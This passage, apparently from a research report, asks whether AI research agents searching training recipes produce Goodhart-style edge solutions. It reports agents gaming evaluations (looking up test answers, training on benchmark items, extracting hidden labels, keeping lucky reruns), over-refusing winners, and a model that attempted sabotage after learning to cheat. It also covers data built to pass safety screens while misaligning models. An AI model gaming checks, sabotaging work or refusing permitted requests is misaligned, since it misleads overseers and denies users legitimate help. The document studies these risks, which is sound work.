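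Logs and ablations are less useful for finding out what else changed in a model, because they usually contain only the measurements that the agent chose or was told to make. A laboratory could partly address this by having a second team that had not seen the search choose a few tests for each winner. Choosing tests for ten winners would take that team far less time than choosing them for 1,600 candidates.

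## Whether larger searches favour edge solutions

New seeds and fresh data expose a lucky candidate, and a careful reading of the code exposes most evaluator exploits. An edge solution passes both checks because its score is real, so someone has to notice that the model is extreme in a way the metric ignores. The worry that strong searches tend to find such solutions predates research agents and began as an argument about much more powerful systems.

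### Edge instantiation and extremal Goodhart

In *Edge instantiation*, an article last edited in 2016, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that for most goals anyone might write down, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions and looks weird to the people who set the goal.

In one of his examples, each fix to an AI agent's task removes one extreme solution and makes another the best. The owner of a workshop tells the agent to fill a cauldron, which should take four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, flooding the workshop scores higher than stopping at four buckets. The owner then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other agents to carry the rest. When the owner changes the score to 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise, the agent keeps pouring, because this raises the chance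 that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. The overlong summaries fit this pattern, because the metric did not constrain their length.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a statistical relative of this idea, extremal Goodhart. People learn how a metric relates to their goal by looking at ordinary cases, and the relationship may not hold where the metric is extreme. Sometimes they fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve that looks straight over the range they had seen. Sometimes the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point:

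G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

G is the goal, M is the metric and a is the value of M at which the change happens. If y is far below x, G drops suddenly once selection pushes M past a. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way.

The winner's curse, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, is a different effect from extremal Goodhart. It accounts for a fairly predictable share of the winner's apparent lead. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, often with little warning.

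### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky was writing about an advanced agent pursuing a goal, and he considers the problem much less severe for weaker agents. Applying his argument to agents that train models takes four premises:

- Agents search a wider range of models and recipes than people did.
- The metric and the developers' intention diverge most at extreme scores.
- Selection reaches scores that extreme.
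- Nobody notices before the model goes into use.

The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Whether agents widen the search

An agent that may edit any line of the training code can search a far larger space than a conventional tuner, but it may not use much of it. In Anthropic's safety searches, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on one earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues found that the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising, which suggests that the agents were searching a small area very thoroughly.

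By default, agents mostly keep to published methods, but the area they search can shift. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it scored better. Developers can also ask for variety. When the system accepted only ideas that a language model judged to be novel, the winner's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 respectively for the human researchers' ideas.

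### Whether metric and intention diverge at extreme scores

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score to train a chatbot or pick among its answers. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the study replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then took whichever of n answers a proxy scored highest and scored that answer with the gold model.

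The gold score rose at first and later fell. It followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α reflects the early benefit of selection, and β reflects the harm that builds up later.

On this curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Past the peak, best-of-n loses the gain slowly as the number of answers grows. If the peak is at d = 2, for example, it takes about 150 answers to reach. About two-thirds of the peak gain remains at 60,000 answers, and it takes about 24 million to lose all of it.

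Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data did less harm. Using a more capable chatbot did not increase the harm, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

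Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Ordinary noise can't explain it, because selection under independent, normally distributed errors keeps raising true quality. Under extremal Goodhart, a proxy might learn from answers of ordinary length that longer is better, and apply that rule to answers of any length. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, which is the same edge solution as in the summariser example.

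A recent study supports the rising part of this curve and adds a ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They proved that, in an idealised setting, no method of selection can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where:

- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers
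- K is the KL divergence that the developers allow
- M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy
- p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt

The gain can grow with the square root of K, as Gao and colleagues found, until it reaches a ceiling set by the information in the preference data. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

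Aouad and colleagues recorded the best gold score that each proxy could achieve with up to 8,192 answers. It grew roughly with √(ln M), as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992), but for the larger ones the predicted form fitted clearly better. The ceiling implies that further selection is useless, but whether it also lowers the gold score depends on the proxy's particular mistakes.

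Both studies used another model in place of people, and both selected among answers. A recipe's validation score is a different kind of metric. If developers want a model that predicts text, and the validation text is fresh and representative, a lower loss is better however low it gets. The loss diverges from their goal when they also want something it doesn't measure, such as harmlessness or speed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that the harm depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which also counts against treating the premise as a general law.

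Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to proving one. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. Under their conditions, the agent ends up doing worse than one that acts without any information, unless its objective contains a great deal of information about what its designers want. The number of bits must be at least

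D(v ‖ b) / p

Here v is the lowest acceptable value of the result, b is roughly the value an agent achieves by maximising an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities v and b. Finally, p is the chance that an agent could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried.

With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p of one in a billion, the designers need about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which many companies could supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large number because they think that describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions in case the first outcomes described prove impossible.

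The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, a developer who rejects one overlong summary learns something about all overlong summaries. An extension of the proof allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent of each other.

Marklund and colleagues describe most known reward hacking as benign. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: with a suitable objective, even one containing very little information, some limited amount of optimisation beats acting without information. A search through a few hundred recipes is much closer to this limited optimisation than to the unlimited agent in their main theorem.

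### Whether selection reaches the extremes

Choosing among finished models is gentler than training on a score, according to the post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose that 10% of the ideas on a list produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developers train models with random ideas from the list until one passes. The chance that it is aligned is then

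(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

however many models failed before it. If they add the test to the training loss instead, training will probably make a small change that lets a misaligned model pass, and the chance stays near 10%.

The post compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it speaks French. Bob announces the sentence in advance on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

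This is a good reason not to treat every kind of selection as equally dangerous, but the calculation assumes that developers produce candidates without using earlier results and stop at the first one that passes. Research agents, such as one in a loop like Karpathy's, use each score to plan the next attempt and keep going after they have found something good. The post acknowledges that real searches use earlier scores, but argues that they are still much closer to random sampling than training is.

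The 50% figure also depends on how well the test identifies aligned models and how many of the listed ideas work. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. A commenter adds that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, which makes repeated attempts less useful. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so training and validation are less distinct than the example suggests.

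How far a search moves from its starting point may matter more than how many candidates it tries. Gao and colleagues found that with best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model grows only like ln n. In reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the previous one, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that builds every recipe on the last winner also starts each step from the previous one. This is only an analogy, since there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two recipes.

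Anthropic's safety searches give mixed evidence. Chen and colleagues found that audit results improved as benchmark scores rose, so there was no sign that selection had reached a harmful extreme. But in the two searches that ran for a week, the highest-scoring models refused too many harmless requests. These edge solutions took little searching to find, because it's easy to make a model refuse more. The claim that larger searches favour edge solutions is therefore most plausible where a simple change to the training recipe raises the score at the expense of something unmeasured. Otherwise, even a very long search may find only slightly better models.

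### Whether anyone notices in time

Extreme models are often easy to notice. A user who asks for a summary and gets back almost the whole article will complain. Chen and colleagues' filter caught the models that refused too much.

The filter worked because the researchers had thought of over-refusal beforehand. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can patch any one failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Yudkowsky also predicts that after one extreme solution is banned, the best remaining solution will be another extreme one. The safety searches partly support this prediction, since both winners finished just inside the limit on refusals. But the new extreme was mild, and the limit, though crude, did most of what the researchers wanted from it.

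Edge solutions are harder to notice when nobody knows what a good result looks like. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes three ways automated alignment research could fail. The agents could sabotage it, openly fail to find a solution, or produce convincing work with errors that nobody detects. An edge solution could easily be an undetected error if it sacrifices a property that nobody can measure yet.

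Agents usually try recipes on small models first, so developers can check for side effects each time they move a recipe to a larger model before release. This gives developers some protection, but only against side effects that their tests can detect.

### What the documented searches found

Sorting the cases from the earlier sections gives an idea of how often edge solutions have appeared so far.

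| Search | Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's loop | A new seed passed as an improvement | Lucky candidate |
| Toledo and colleagues' Kaggle agents | Validation scores favoured weaker final entries | Lucky candidate |
| Aggarwal and colleagues' task selection | A method fitted six models and did no better on a seventh | Lucky candidate |
| Weak-to-strong agents | Agents kept the best of many seeds | Lucky candidate |
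| InnovationEval | Agents reran jobs and kept the luckier checkpoints | Lucky candidate |
| Kaggle chatbot competition | A bug reported a perfect loss | Evaluator exploit |
| AIRS-Bench | An agent looked up the test answers | Evaluator exploit |
| Recitation checker, first study | Codex wrote verse numbers into its programs | Evaluator exploit |
| PostTrainBench | Agents trained on benchmark questions | Evaluator exploit |
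| Weak-to-strong agents | Agents extracted labels from the scoring service | Evaluator exploit |
| The AI Scientist v2 | The system replaced the supplied data | Evaluator exploit |
| PostTrainBench | A function-calling specialist beat Google's assistant | Possible edge solution |
| Specialist agents' image task | The fastest recipe barely met the accuracy limit | Mild edge solution |
| Anthropic's safety searches | The winners followed instructions less well | Mild edge solution |
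| Anthropic's week-long safety searches | The top-scoring models refused harmless requests | Edge solution |

Luck and exploits account for 11 of the 15 rows. These cases are not a random sample, so the proportion means little, but there are good reasons for the imbalance.

Every search with noisy scores produces some lucky candidates. Exploits are rarer, but they often raise the score by a suspiciously large amount, and a reviewer can usually point to the line of code responsible. An edge solution has no such line, so to recognise one, researchers have to measure something outside the metric and decide that they care about it. Nobody has done this for the function-calling specialist, for example. Few edge solutions have been identified partly because few tests have looked for them.

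The rest is probably real. In a Kaggle competition the metric is nearly the whole goal, because the organisers want accurate predictions and don't mind how strange the model is. Many of the searches also trained small models for minutes or a few hours, which limits how much any recipe can change a model.

Winning models that are narrow or have lost other capabilities come closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Their scores can hold up on new questions, and they do well partly by giving up something the metric doesn't measure, as in Russell's observation. A company that needs a model only for function calling might still be very happy with a specialist.

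### How agents differ from blind search

A random sweep can find a leak only by chance, because it has no representation of the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories help explain the difference between a sweep and an agent. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, while causal and adversarial Goodhart need someone to act. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims acts knowing how others will judge the result.

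Research agents can do both, because they can read the task description, work out how the evaluator computes the score and plan around it. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and warned that their formulas might break down once models could. The agents that recovered hidden labels by changing one answer at a time were capable of such manipulation, so the formulas may not hold for them.

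But an agent, unlike a sweep, can also obey a rule against cheating. Both Anthropic's safety searches and PostTrainBench had such rules. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of records, while 14% of Opus 4.6's PostTrainBench runs were flagged for contamination. The tasks, models and checks all differed, so we can't tell from these rates how much the rules helped. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data.

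Whether reasoning raises or lowers the number of exploits is therefore an open question, but it should be fairly easy to study. Researchers could give an agent and a blind search the same code with a planted leak, and run the agent with and without a rule against exploiting the leak.

Yudkowsky argues that a single stage that ranks solutions by score can be enough to bring back edge solutions, such as a summary as long as the article, even when the agent understands that nobody wants them. Research loops usually have such a stage. Suppose an agent proposes ten sensible edits to the summariser, and one happens to lengthen the summaries, so that they capture more facts and score highest. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring edit will keep that one, whatever the agent understood. After fifty such rounds, the summaries could be very long even though no one proposed long summaries.

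Developers could let the agent reject a winning model that it thinks doesn't serve the purpose of the search. This would apply the agent's judgment during selection, but it would also give a dishonest or mistaken agent more influence over the result. A length limit is simpler, provided someone foresees the need for it.

### From an extreme recipe to an unwanted disposition

So far the edge solutions have been extreme in visible ways, such as excessive caution. An extreme recipe could also cause a more serious problem by giving a model an unwanted disposition, a tendency that persists in situations unlike its training.

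An agent's cheating does not automatically pass to the model it trains. If an agent puts benchmark answers in the training data, the model learns the answers but gets no practice in cheating. The model is more likely to learn to cheat when the training recipe rewards it for gaming a test. Owain Evans, who researches such effects, described an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Anthropic trained a model in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model became more broadly misaligned, and it attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it in a real codebase for safety research.

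This effect, in which narrow training has broad bad consequences, is called emergent misalignment. It seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the model's conduct. The talk *Emergent Misalignment* describes models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. When the researchers used secure code instead, no misalignment appeared, and when the prompts requested insecure code, there was almost none. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* similarly reports that a model did not learn to hack test cases from examples in which the prompt asked for the hack. Two training recipes could therefore contain the same bad code and produce very different models, which a coding benchmark might not distinguish.

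Further training often removes the effect, at least on the surface. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested several kinds of corrective training on misaligned models and found little misalignment afterwards in most cases, whatever its cause. But *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises work in which three remedies succeeded on the standard test, yet the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original training data. An agent that used the standard test to choose remedies would have counted all three as solutions.

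*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a deliberate search can find training data that passes a safety screen and still misaligns a model. A search for a high benchmark score would favour harmful data only if that data also raised the score, or came with something that did.

Laboratories have to judge this risk without direct measurements of how selection affects dispositions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. A weaker supporting claim is that the specific training processes are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

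Comparing winners with less successful candidates from the same search would give better evidence. Chen and colleagues did this for two failures, but they tested only for the failure each search had targeted. For all ten failures, researchers could retrain the winner and one method from the middle of the leaderboard with three seeds each. This would take 60 runs, or about 30 hours on one GPU. They could then test the retrained models on behaviour that no search had tried to improve, including with prompts that resemble the training data.

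If the winners behaved worse than the middle methods on those tests with every seed, selection would be the likely cause. The evidence would be stronger if the difference grew with search length, and stronger still if removing one part of the recipe removed both the high score and the bad behaviour. If the winners behaved no worse, this would be fairly good evidence against the worry for small models and short training runs, which nearly all current searches use.
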